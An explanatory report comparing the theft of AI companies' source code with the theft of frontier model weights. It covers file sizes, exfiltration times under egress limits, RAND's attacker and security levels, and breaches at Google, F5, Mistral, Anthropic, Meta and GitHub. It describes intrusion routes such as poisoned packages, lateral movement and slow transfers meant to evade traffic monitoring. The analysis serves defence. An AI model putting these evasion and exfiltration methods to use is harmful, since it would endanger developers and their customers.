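# Stealing source code and stealing frontier model weights: how the two differ

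## What source code and model weights are, and how large each is

An intruder may want to copy an artificial intelligence (AI) company's source code or its model weights. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, including the programs that train an AI model and serve it to customers. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that together determine what a model does. Both are stored as files, and anyone who can read a file can in principle copy it. A company's source code may fill a few gigabytes, and its engineers read and rewrite it every working day. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, can fill terabytes, and few people ever need to read them.

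There is also more direct evidence about the theft of source code than about the theft of frontier weights. Intruders have been stealing source code from technology companies for well over a decade, and many of those thefts are public. The evidence about weight theft comes mostly from calculation, experiments and the judgement of security experts.

### What a repository holds

Programmers keep source code in a repository, which stores the code and a record of who changed which line, when, and usually why. To work on the code, an engineer normally copies the repository to a laptop or development machine, often with its whole history. An AI developer's repositories typically contain the code that cleans the training data, defines the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the learned numbers fit), runs training across thousands of processors, and answers users' requests.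 They also contain configuration files and, occasionally, passwords or access keys that should have been stored elsewhere.

Source code is text, so it takes up little storage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines as an example of large and complex know-how. At forty characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. Repositories grow to gigabytes because they accumulate years of history, test data and other people's code.

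Anyone who has source code, including a thief, can read it, change it and rebuild the program from it. Someone who reads a company's training code learns how the company trains its models and can use the same methods on a different model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call such know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques that improve AI systems, whether engineers have written them into code or documents or only remember them. Some of these techniques can be explained aloud in a few sentences, so they can also get out without a theft of code.

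### What a weight file holds

A language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds. At the start of training these numbers are random. The training code feeds in a batch of text, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. The training code is short compared with the weights it produces, and most of the expense is for data and computing power.

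In an earlier study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024) cited outsiders' figures for that expense. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor, the chip that does most of this arithmetic, running for a year). Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives a public account of a more recent model. Mistral, an AI company in Paris, trained its Mistral Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. That is about 670 GPU-years, on much newer chips than GPT-4 had. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it.

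During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point. Each checkpoint is as large as the finished model, but it may be less capable. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 early in October 2026, gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and then published the resulting weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mistral reports 28% for the preview and 41% for the later version. An intruder who copied the earlier checkpoint would have had a full-sized but noticeably weaker model.

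To run a model, a company loads its weights onto inference servers, which hold the weights in memory and use them to answer users' requests. A large model may need several servers, each holding part of the weights. Unlike a machine used only for storage, these servers have to communicate with the outside world for the product to work.

A weight file contains large grids of numbers, with labels identifying the layer each grid belongs to and little else. It has nothing like the comments or function names in source code. Researchers can work out parts of what goes on inside a model, but nobody can read the file as an engineer reads a program, or correct a fault by editing a line. Someone who has the file can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the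 Scales* that once weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the safety training away. A thief with a private copy can do the same.

According to RAND, a thief needs only two things besides the weights. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in 2024. The other is the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights anyway. A thief needs much more to make use of source code. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, a weight file gives an adversary a capability they can use at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to an actor with the processors, data and engineers to apply it. Such an actor can apply the method to one model after another. The distinction is imperfect, because weights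 can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### How large a weight file is

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers. Engineers call each learned number a parameter, and the average storage used for each is the model's bits per parameter, commonly 16 before compression. There are 8 bits in a byte, so:

**size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits the same model takes up 1 TB, and at 4 bits 500 gigabytes (GB). Storing each parameter with fewer bits makes it less exact and usually reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

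Mistral Large 4 is a convenient check on the formula because it is about this size and anyone can download it. Mistral rounds its parameter count to one trillion, while Maier gives about 1.05 trillion. At 8 bits, the formula predicts 1.05 TB for Maier's count, and Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, lists 1.1 TB. Files with very few bits per parameter are larger than their names suggest. Unsloth's "2-bit" version takes up 378 GB, where a strict 2 bits would give about 263 GB. Such versions keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, so the average here is close to 2.9 bits. The formula still holds if one uses this average instead of the number in the file's name.

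Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion "active" parameters, under 5% of the total. The model consists partly of 128 blocks called experts, and for each token it uses 4 of them plus one that it always uses. This saves computation, but the active count understates how much a thief would have to copy, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and a working copy needs all of them.

Some open models are larger, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The sizes of the leading American developers' closed models are harder to calculate because the developers seldom publish parameter counts. RAND's statement that frontier weights reach terabytes relies, for GPT-4, on an outside estimate. One trillion parameters is therefore a round figure of a plausible order of magnitude,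 and the true number for any closed model could be several times higher or lower.

### How long each takes to move

Exfiltration is the transfer of stolen data out of a victim's network. A 2 TB weight file is 400 times as large as a 5 GB set of repositories, so exfiltrating it over the same link takes 400 times as long. The times below assume the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else.

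| What is moved | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of repositories | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 67 minutes |
| One trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| One trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

One gigabit per second is an ordinary speed for an office connection, and data centres have far faster ones. At that speed, an intruder could copy the full weight file overnight, so size alone is a poor defence. Size matters more when there is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given time. With a cap of 10 Mbit/s, stealing the weights would take two and a half weeks, while stealing the code would still take little more than an hour.

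A transfer that takes two and a half weeks helps the defender only if somebody is watching. The intruder has to finish it within the dwell time, the period between breaking in and being found, and RAND notes that most of the advanced groups in this field go undiscovered for years.

A theft is easier to spot in network traffic when the stolen file is large compared with the normal volume. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, companies that serve models to the public often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. If a site normally sends out 500 GB a day, another 5 GB raises the total by 1%, which could look like ordinary variation. Another 2 TB raises it to five times the usual figure. A thief can spread the transfer over a longer time to avoid notice, but Rinberg and colleagues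 observe that if this takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the copy is complete. A thief taking source code doesn't face this trade-off, because all of it fits within the normal variation of a single day.

RAND thinks weights can feasibly be protected, partly because frontier models are large, and it expects them to grow. The arithmetic supports that view only where the defender limits or monitors outgoing traffic, since size doesn't otherwise hinder a thief. Compression helps the thief, as the middle row of the table shows.

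### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

How much any of this hinders a thief depends on the thief. A 2024 RAND study sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that a system at SL3, for example, can likely stop most OC3 attackers.

| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | Typical actors | Matching defence |
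|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
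| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state support | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Insiders fit the third row awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend but starts with access that an outside group would need months to gain. RAND placed the two together because defending against them costs about the same. The wording is also more tentative at the top of the scale, where an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The levels rest on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 specialists, and no one has tested them against actual thefts of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scales to know-how, and they note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at SL2 if it thinks the weights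 are the more likely target.

### What is on the public record

Public reports describe many thefts of source code, some from companies that had invested heavily in security. RAND names Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite such investment. According to press reports from 2010, the intruders at Google had become able to alter source code. In 2022, Microsoft confirmed that a group called Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code.

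The list is much shorter for weights. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in at the developer's own cluster, the linked machines on which it trains or serves its models. The closest recent incident involved a different kind of company, Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to other businesses. Intruders twice got into systems it used in October 2026, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". It is unclear from that phrase whether they obtained any weights.

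As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder taking weights from a frontier developer's own cluster. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that had copied a rival's model would have good reason to keep it secret.

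## State intrusions into source code: Google in 2009 and F5 in 2025

Two intrusions show how outsiders have reached technology companies' source code and what they could do with it. In 2009 intruders got into Google and many other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. In August 2025 F5, a Seattle company whose products direct network traffic for many large organisations, learned that intruders had long had access to its systems. Both companies confirmed a theft, but the details are less certain. Some come from the companies and the US government, others from security firms or unnamed people who spoke to the press.

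State involvement is also clearer in the F5 case. F5 told regulators that a "nation-state threat actor" was responsible, though it named no country. Google said the attack on it originated in China, but a day later Villeneuve (2010) noted in *Google's New Approach* that the Chinese government's role was unclear.

### How the intruders reached Google's code

Google disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company had detected it in mid-December and found that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. It also found that similar attacks had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google gave no date for the first break-in, so the time between break-in and detection is unknown. It also did not specify what the attackers had taken, and eWeek reported that its chief legal officer, David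 Drummond, declined to do so.

The technical account comes mostly from McAfee, a maker of antivirus software. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, someone at the victim company used a Windows computer to open a malicious web page, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were using it before Microsoft had a fix, so even a fully updated computer would have been vulnerable.

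An intruder who breaks into one employee's computer usually still has to reach the machine that holds the company's code, a step security specialists call lateral movement. In March 2010 George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said the Aurora intruders had done this by targeting the computers of a few employees who controlled the source code management system, according to GigaLaw's *Google's Chinese Hackers Stole Source Code, Firm Says* (2010). Such a system runs a company's repositories and determines who can read or change the code. An intruder who controls a privileged employee's computer can use that employee's permissions, and the resulting activity may look like ordinary work. LinuxSecurity quotes Kurtz as saying that in some cases the intruders downloaded code to places outside the company's firewall.

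Kurtz was describing the whole campaign, which he believed had breached at least 30 companies and perhaps as many as 100. CRN's report on his conference talk, *RSA*, lists Intel and Adobe among the companies attacked. It is hard to tell which of his findings apply to Google. That Google lost source code is therefore a security firm's claim, consistent with what Google admitted but more specific. McAfee also sold protection against such attacks and had some interest in making the problem sound serious. Even so, Perforce (2010), whose code management software Google used, said in its reply to McAfee that it "stands to reason" that hackers who want intellectual property would go to the system that stores it.

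### How weakly companies protected their code

Kurtz called source code management systems "underprotected and not very well monitored". He said this was partly because they let people around the world work on the same code, and each of those people is a possible way in. He also said that most companies kept few logs of activity in these systems. Without good logs, a company that discovers an intruder has trouble working out which files the intruder copied.

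McAfee's researchers examined Perforce's software as an example. CIO magazine reported that the software sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts, and ran with more privileges than it needed. The Dutch magazine Computable added that anyone who broke into a developer's computer could easily get at the source code on it. Perforce replied that its product had security features, some of which McAfee had not used, and agreed to follow several of the recommendations.

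Accounts differ on whether these weaknesses played any part in the attacks. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, a short case description from a foundation that supports open-source software, says the intruders most likely exploited them. CIO reported that they had little to do with the attacks. CIO's account seems more probable, because someone working from a privileged employee's computer can use that employee's access to the code and doesn't need a flaw in the software that guards it.

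An intruder with an employee's permission to save changes could alter the code. Both CNCF and Computable mention this possibility. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Letter to the Editor(s) of The New York Times* quotes the newspaper's warning that "subtle, undetected changes" could give attackers secret access to whatever customers did with the software. Google's statement describes a theft but mentions no altered code, and it is not publicly known whether anyone tried to make such changes.

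It is also unclear why the intruders wanted Google's code. Google had evidence that one of their main goals was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appear to have reached only two accounts, where they saw information such as the creation date and a subject line, but not the contents of any emails. It is plausible that they stole code to look for a way into particular people's mail, but Google never said that this was the reason.

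### How the intruders reached F5's code

F5's main product family, BIG-IP, sits between a company's users and its servers. It spreads incoming traffic across the servers and blocks some kinds of attack. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025), F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

F5 gave its official account in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on 15 October 2025. F5 learned of the intruders on 9 August. The intruders had "long-term, persistent access" to several systems, including one where engineers develop BIG-IP and another where engineers keep technical notes. They took files containing part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix. Some files also described how a small percentage of customers had configured or installed F5's products.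 F5 found no evidence that the intruders had reached its customer-relations or financial systems, or the code of NGINX, another widely used F5 product.

Beazley Security (2025) gives a longer list of the stolen material, based on F5's briefings and on data from firms that helped with the response. The list includes design documents, internal tests and crash dumps (records of what a program was doing when it failed). F5's filing neither confirms nor contradicts the security firm's list.

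In its filing, F5 did not say how the intruders got in, when the break-in began or how the company found them. Unnamed people whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg that it began in late 2023. They said the intruders exploited F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. The intruders then moved to the company's VMware systems, which run many virtual computers on one physical machine, and stayed almost completely quiet for more than a year. One of the sources said they were waiting for the company's logs to be deleted. Detailed logs are expensive to store, and many companies delete them after about a year.

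If this account is right, the dwell time was roughly twenty months. F5 told customers that the intruders had been there for at least 12 months, according to another Bloomberg report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). The two figures are compatible, since the shorter one is a minimum. Either would be long compared with the median of 14 days across all the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The median was 122 days for espionage cases, which Mandiant groups with those of North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

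F5's case resembles a wider campaign. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes malware that has given intruders lasting access to American technology and legal firms. Gizmodo reports that the intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. *BRICKSTORM*, a shorter account of the same research, says they stayed so long partly because they often install the malware on network equipment and VMware systems, which tend to lack the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Brickstorm was the malware at F5 and that Chinese state-backed hackers were behind the attack. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. F5 has not published either of the sources' claims, but it offered customers a guide to finding the intruders in their own networks.

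A week after the disclosure, F5's chief information security officer, Christopher Burger, wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven". This is consistent with Bloomberg's account of how the intruders got in, but it is too general to confirm it.

### What F5's customers had to do

On the day of F5's filing, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies. Its main finding was that the theft posed "an imminent threat to federal networks using F5 devices and software", as quoted in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

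*Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), from the French security team CERT-Renater, reproduces the full directive. Agencies had to find all their BIG-IP products and check whether the management interfaces, which administrators use to control the devices, were reachable from the public internet. They had a week to install F5's latest updates on the most important products and until 31 October for the rest. They also had to disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported and send CISA a detailed inventory by early December.

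F5 similarly advised its other customers to update as soon as possible and keep management interfaces off the internet. By 22 October customers had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times. F5 was less alarmed than CISA. It knew of no unpublished flaw that was critical or that would let an attacker run code remotely, and it had seen no one exploiting the flaws described in the stolen files. The two positions are compatible, because F5 was describing the flaws it knew about, while CISA was also worried about flaws the intruders might find later by studying the code.

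Customers did not get this advice until 67 days after F5 discovered the intruders. F5 said it had been working with law enforcement, and on 12 September the US Justice Department determined that delaying disclosure was warranted. During the 67 days, the intruders may have known about flaws in customers' equipment that the customers were unaware of.

The main facts of the two cases, with the kind of evidence for each, are as follows.

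| | Google, 2009 | F5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Security firm: a malicious web page and a browser flaw | Press, unnamed sources: F5's own software, exposed to the internet |
| Route to the repository | Security firm: the computers of employees who controlled the code system | Official: reached the BIG-IP development system. Press, unnamed sources: by way of VMware systems |
| Dwell time | Official: detected in mid-December. Start unknown | Official: "long-term". Press, unnamed sources: from late 2023 to August 2025 |
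| What left | Official: intellectual property. Security firm: source code | Official: part of BIG-IP's code, records of unfixed flaws, some customer configurations |
| What it was good for | Security firm: copying products, finding flaws, altering code. Actual use unknown | Official: finding flaws in customers' devices. Actual use unknown |

### Finding flaws in software that customers run

A rival company might steal source code to copy a product, but a state's intelligence service may care more about the product's users. According to the Inquirer, Mandiant says the hackers behind Brickstorm steal code from popular technology providers, search it for flaws and use those flaws to break into the providers' customers. One theft from F5 could therefore help hackers break into thousands of other organisations.

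Source code makes the search for flaws easier because customers normally receive a program only in the form that a processor executes. Specialists can work backwards from that form, but slowly, and without the names and comments in the original code. CISA's directive mentions both static and dynamic analysis of the stolen code. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example to find a place where it fails to check input from outside. Dynamic analysis runs the program to see how it reacts to unusual input. Tests and crash dumps, if the intruders did take them, would help with both, since a crash is often the first sign of a flaw that an attacker can use.

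The intruders could do more with a flaw in a BIG-IP device than with one in an ordinary office computer. CISA warned that they could obtain passwords and access keys stored on the device and use them to move further into the customer's network. Security experts told Bloomberg that the intruders might also be able to watch or manipulate the traffic passing through the device.

Records of unfixed flaws are useful even sooner, because F5's engineers have already found the flaws. Intruders were stealing such records well before 2025. A 2011 McAfee study of long-running intrusions listed bug databases alongside source code among the things that mostly Western companies had lost over the previous five or six years. The records lose much of their value when customers install the fixes, which is one reason for CISA's short deadlines. The code remains useful for longer, since each new version of a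 product usually keeps most of the old one.

After the theft from Google, a commenter on Slashdot (2010) argued that a company has good reason to worry when attackers become better able to search its code for flaws, because all code potentially contains them, even when the best specialists write it. The commenter was replying to someone who had said that any flaw a thief can find by reading the code was already there, and the company should have found it first. The reply seems right for a product as large as BIG-IP, since F5 was working on a number of unfixed flaws when the intruders got into its records.

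Attackers have exploited BIG-IP flaws since the theft, but it isn't known whether the stolen files helped them. According to GCVE, a public database, CISA added one such flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 March 2026 and set a three-day deadline for dealing with it. GCVE's German-language advisory *F5 BIG-IP und F5OS* lists this flaw together with F5's notices from October 2025. In September 2026 F5 fixed another flaw that attackers were already using. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it potentially put more than 15,000 deployments at risk. Attackers can find flaws without the source code, or learn about them by comparing a program before and after a fix. These cases show that BIG-IP remained a target and had flaws that attackers could use, but they reveal little about the theft itself.

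### Preparing changes to the code

An intruder who can write to a repository may be able to plant a flaw instead of looking for one. A software company builds its source code into a finished program, marks it as genuine and sends it to customers as an update. If an intruder adds a backdoor before the build, the company delivers it with the update. Customers have no obvious reason to be suspicious, since the update comes from the company and security specialists advise installing updates promptly.

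Altering source code is much harder than copying it. The change has to work, survive other engineers' edits to the code around it and get past anyone who reviews it. It also stays in the repository's history under some employee's name. An intruder who only copies the code avoids these risks, but a copy would help someone plan a later change, because it shows where a few extra lines might pass as ordinary work.

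F5 has found no evidence that the intruders altered its source code or build systems, and two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed and supported that conclusion. The firms could examine the code itself, so the finding depends less on old logs than an account of the intruders' movements would. The finding mattered because CISA was ordering agencies to install F5's updates within days, and if the intruders had altered the code, those updates could have spread the change across the government. For some products, CISA also told agencies to compare each file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the one F5 had published. This check can detect a file that someone swapped or damaged on its way to the customer, but not a change that someone made inside F5 before the company computed the checksum.

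### Why a state would want to stay

A copy of source code starts to go out of date almost immediately. Engineers add features, rewrite old parts and fix flaws every working day, so an intruder who leaves after one download has to guess which flaws in the copy still exist. An intruder who stays can take the new version when it matters and read reports of new flaws while the company is still fixing them, and may also be able to change the code later. A finished weight file, by contrast, does not change, so one complete copy is enough until the developer trains a new version.

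Each login and download gives the defender another chance to notice an intruder. Bloomberg's account of F5 suggests that the intruders took this risk seriously. If they really were quiet for more than a year, they gave up a steady supply of new code for a better chance of staying hidden, and could still take a recent version at the end. Their long stay is therefore stronger evidence for the value of being able to come back than for the value of watching code change.

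The silence would also have made the investigation harder. By August 2025, a company that deletes its logs after a year would have had no record of a break-in from late 2023, though it could still have looked up how the intruders got in if it had kept them for two years.

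## Source code that left AI companies in 2026: Mistral and Claude Code

The intruders at F5 apparently spent more than a year inside the company before anyone noticed. In 2026, two AI developers lost source code much faster. At the end of March, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. In May, a criminal group offered for sale what it described as Mistral's internal code, after a poisoned software package had reached a Mistral developer's computer. Both companies acknowledged the incidents. The amount and importance of the code Mistral lost are less certain, because most of those details come from the thieves.

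### How a poisoned package reached Mistral

For common tasks, such as drawing a menu or sending a request over the internet, programmers install packages that other people have written and published for free. They get these from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An installation tool fetches the packages a project needs, then the packages those packages need, so a single project can end up with hundreds. Few programmers read all this code before they run it. Someone can therefore publish a malicious version of a popular package and run code inside many companies without attacking any of them directly, which is called a supply chain attack.

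The package in Mistral's case was TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack is downloaded more than 177 million times a week and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The poisoned version collected developers' passwords, cloud secrets and keys for logging in to other machines. According to ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*, TeamPCP first appeared in late 2025. The group steals credentials from the automated systems that companies use to build and release software, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. Any victim that publishes its own packages can therefore spread the infection.

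Mistral AI's security advisory *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that an automated worm (a program that spreads by itself) led to infected versions of the company's software development kits. Outside developers use these kits to call Mistral's models from their own programs. The first infected versions appeared on npm at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and all of them were gone within hours. The malicious code in the npm versions failed because it referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version worked on Linux, where it started looking for credentials as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral told anyone who had installed an infected version to replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

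TeamPCP probably didn't single out Mistral. The security firm SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 infected packages on npm and two on PyPI, with 404 malicious versions in all. Sixty-five of the packages came from UiPath, which makes automation software. TeamPCP seems to have infected whoever installed one of the packages and then looked at what it had collected, whereas the intruders in Operation Aurora, according to McAfee, picked out the few employees who controlled the code.

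### What TeamPCP claimed and what Mistral confirmed

TeamPCP said it had about 450 of Mistral's repositories, totaling about 5 GB. It described them as code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking (measuring how well a model performs), model delivery and inference, some of it for future projects. The group asked for $25,000 and promised to sell to only one buyer, who could be Mistral itself. It said it would publish everything for free if nobody bought the code within a week.

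Mistral, which closed its investigation on 14 May, confirmed much less. Its advisory traced the incident to one developer's device, reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and did not mention stolen repositories. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* therefore called the group's claims "strictly unverified". However, TechRadar reports that Mistral also confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, the kind of system McAfee's George Kurtz had called underprotected in 2010. Mistral has not explained how the attackers got from the developer's device to this system, but the obvious possibility is that they used credentials found on the device.

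| | TeamPCP's claim | Mistral's account |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | About 450 repositories, 5 GB | No figure. Attackers compromised a codebase management system |
| Kind of code | Training, fine-tuning, benchmarking, model delivery, inference | Not part of the core code repositories |
| Other systems | No claim reported | No compromise of hosted services, managed user data, or research and testing environments |
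| Public packages | Part of a wider campaign | Infected for a few hours |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Code for running an experiment can be stored in a repository while the experiment runs on different machines, so TeamPCP could have copied training code without entering a research environment. The main disagreement is about how much the code matters, and neither side is neutral, since TeamPCP wants to sell the code and Mistral wants to play down the loss. It is also unclear what Mistral counts as "core". If it means the code that runs its products, research code could fall outside the definition and still interest a competitor.

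A later theft gives some indirect evidence about the number of repositories. A week after the TanStack attack, TeamPCP stole code from GitHub and claimed to have about 4,000 of its internal repositories. According to MyBroadband's *Github hacked, bidding war for source code at R1.6 million* (2026), GitHub called the group's claims "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) later put the number at about 3,800. TeamPCP had exaggerated by only about 5%, which makes 450 a believable number for Mistral, though it doesn't show what those repositories contained.

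### The second sale

On 17 September 2026, a new advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. The next day, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. A few days later, Amir (2026) wrote in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on offer looked a lot like the code from May.

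If it was the same code, Mistral's denial was accurate but not very reassuring, because an old copy can be resold without a new break-in. The advertisement also appeared despite earlier arrests. On 26 August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being core members of TeamPCP. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that the Australian Federal Police, who investigated with the FBI, believe the group compromised more than a thousand organisations and stole the credentials of over half a million users. The seller in September might have been another member, a customer from May or someone else who had received a copy.

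### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that accidentally included about 500,000 lines of internal source code in some 1,900 files. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers, and acts on the replies, for example by editing files or running commands. Customers need a copy of the program to use it, but they normally get a condensed version that is hard for people to read.

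Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data*. Packaging means gathering the files customers need into a single download, so an internal file included by mistake goes to everyone who installs the release. Anthropic said the leaked files contained no sensitive customer data or credentials.

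The leak did not expose any model weights, which stay on the servers when a customer uses Claude Code. Anyone who read the code could learn how Anthropic's engineers had built a product around the model, but would still have needed access to a model to use it. This kind of accident is also less likely with weights because they are so much larger. At forty characters a line, 500,000 lines of code come to about 20 MB, which is easy to overlook in a release. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which is 25,000 times as much. Somebody would probably notice that before the release, and if not, customers would notice when they tried to download it.

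Copies of the code spread almost at once. By the morning of 1 April, Anthropic had used a copyright takedown request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS cites. The removals are better evidence of the code's rapid spread than of its containment, because a takedown does not affect copies that users keep on their own disks. A programmer then used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages. A rewrite is harder to suppress because copyright protects the way a program is written more than the functions it performs.

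### One employee's access

In October, Meta said that attackers had used stolen employee credentials to copy material from its private GitHub repositories (Kovacs, 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*). About 99% of it was business information, mainly product code, according to The Yeshiva World's *META DATA BREACH*, and the rest included personal data that employees had uploaded by mistake. Meta said that nobody had breached its internal systems and that it had seen no sign that the attackers had singled it out.

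The same pattern appears outside AI companies. In November, the password manager 1Password confirmed that a hacker had got into an employee's GitHub account and compromised source code, but not customers' password vaults (Jones, 2026, *1Password says hacker breached employee GitHub account and stole limited customer data*). The GitHub theft in May also began with one employee's device, where the poisoned software was an extension for Visual Studio Code, which many developers use to write code.

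In all these thefts, as far as the companies have described them, the attackers started with an employee's computer or credentials. This is hard to avoid because developers need access to the code they work on. They also rely on packages, editor extensions and other outside tools, which often run with the developer's permissions. A company that trusts all its engineers can still lose its code through a tool one of them installed. In June, researchers, not thieves, also reached internal code at OpenAI.

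Companies can reduce the risk by letting each employee open only the repositories that the job requires. GitHub lost about 3,800 repositories after attackers compromised a single device, which suggests that the device gave them very broad access. Companies can also wait a few days before installing new versions of packages. Mistral's infected kits were available for only a few hours, so a customer with such a rule would not have installed them. The rule would need exceptions for urgent fixes, such as those that F5's customers had good reason to install as quickly as possible.

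At 1 Gbit/s, attackers with access would need 40 seconds to copy the 5 GB that TeamPCP claimed to have, and less than a second to copy files the size of Claude Code's. Mistral's investigation lasted about three days, and Anthropic began removing copies within a day or so. Either response would have been quick enough to interrupt a slow transfer of weights, but too slow to stop someone from copying the code.

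Companies can undo some of the damage afterwards by replacing exposed access keys, as Meta did with the keys in its repositories, because a stolen key is useless once cancelled. But even if a company rewrites its stolen code, whoever has the old copy can still read and use it. The same is true of stolen weights. Code differs from weights mainly in that more people and tools can reach it and a thief needs less time to take it.

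### What the asking price says about the code

TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral's code and said the price was negotiable, while leading models reportedly cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. An asking price mostly reflects what a seller expects to get from the buyers it can reach. For several reasons, that might be far below what the code was worth to Mistral or could be worth to a rival.

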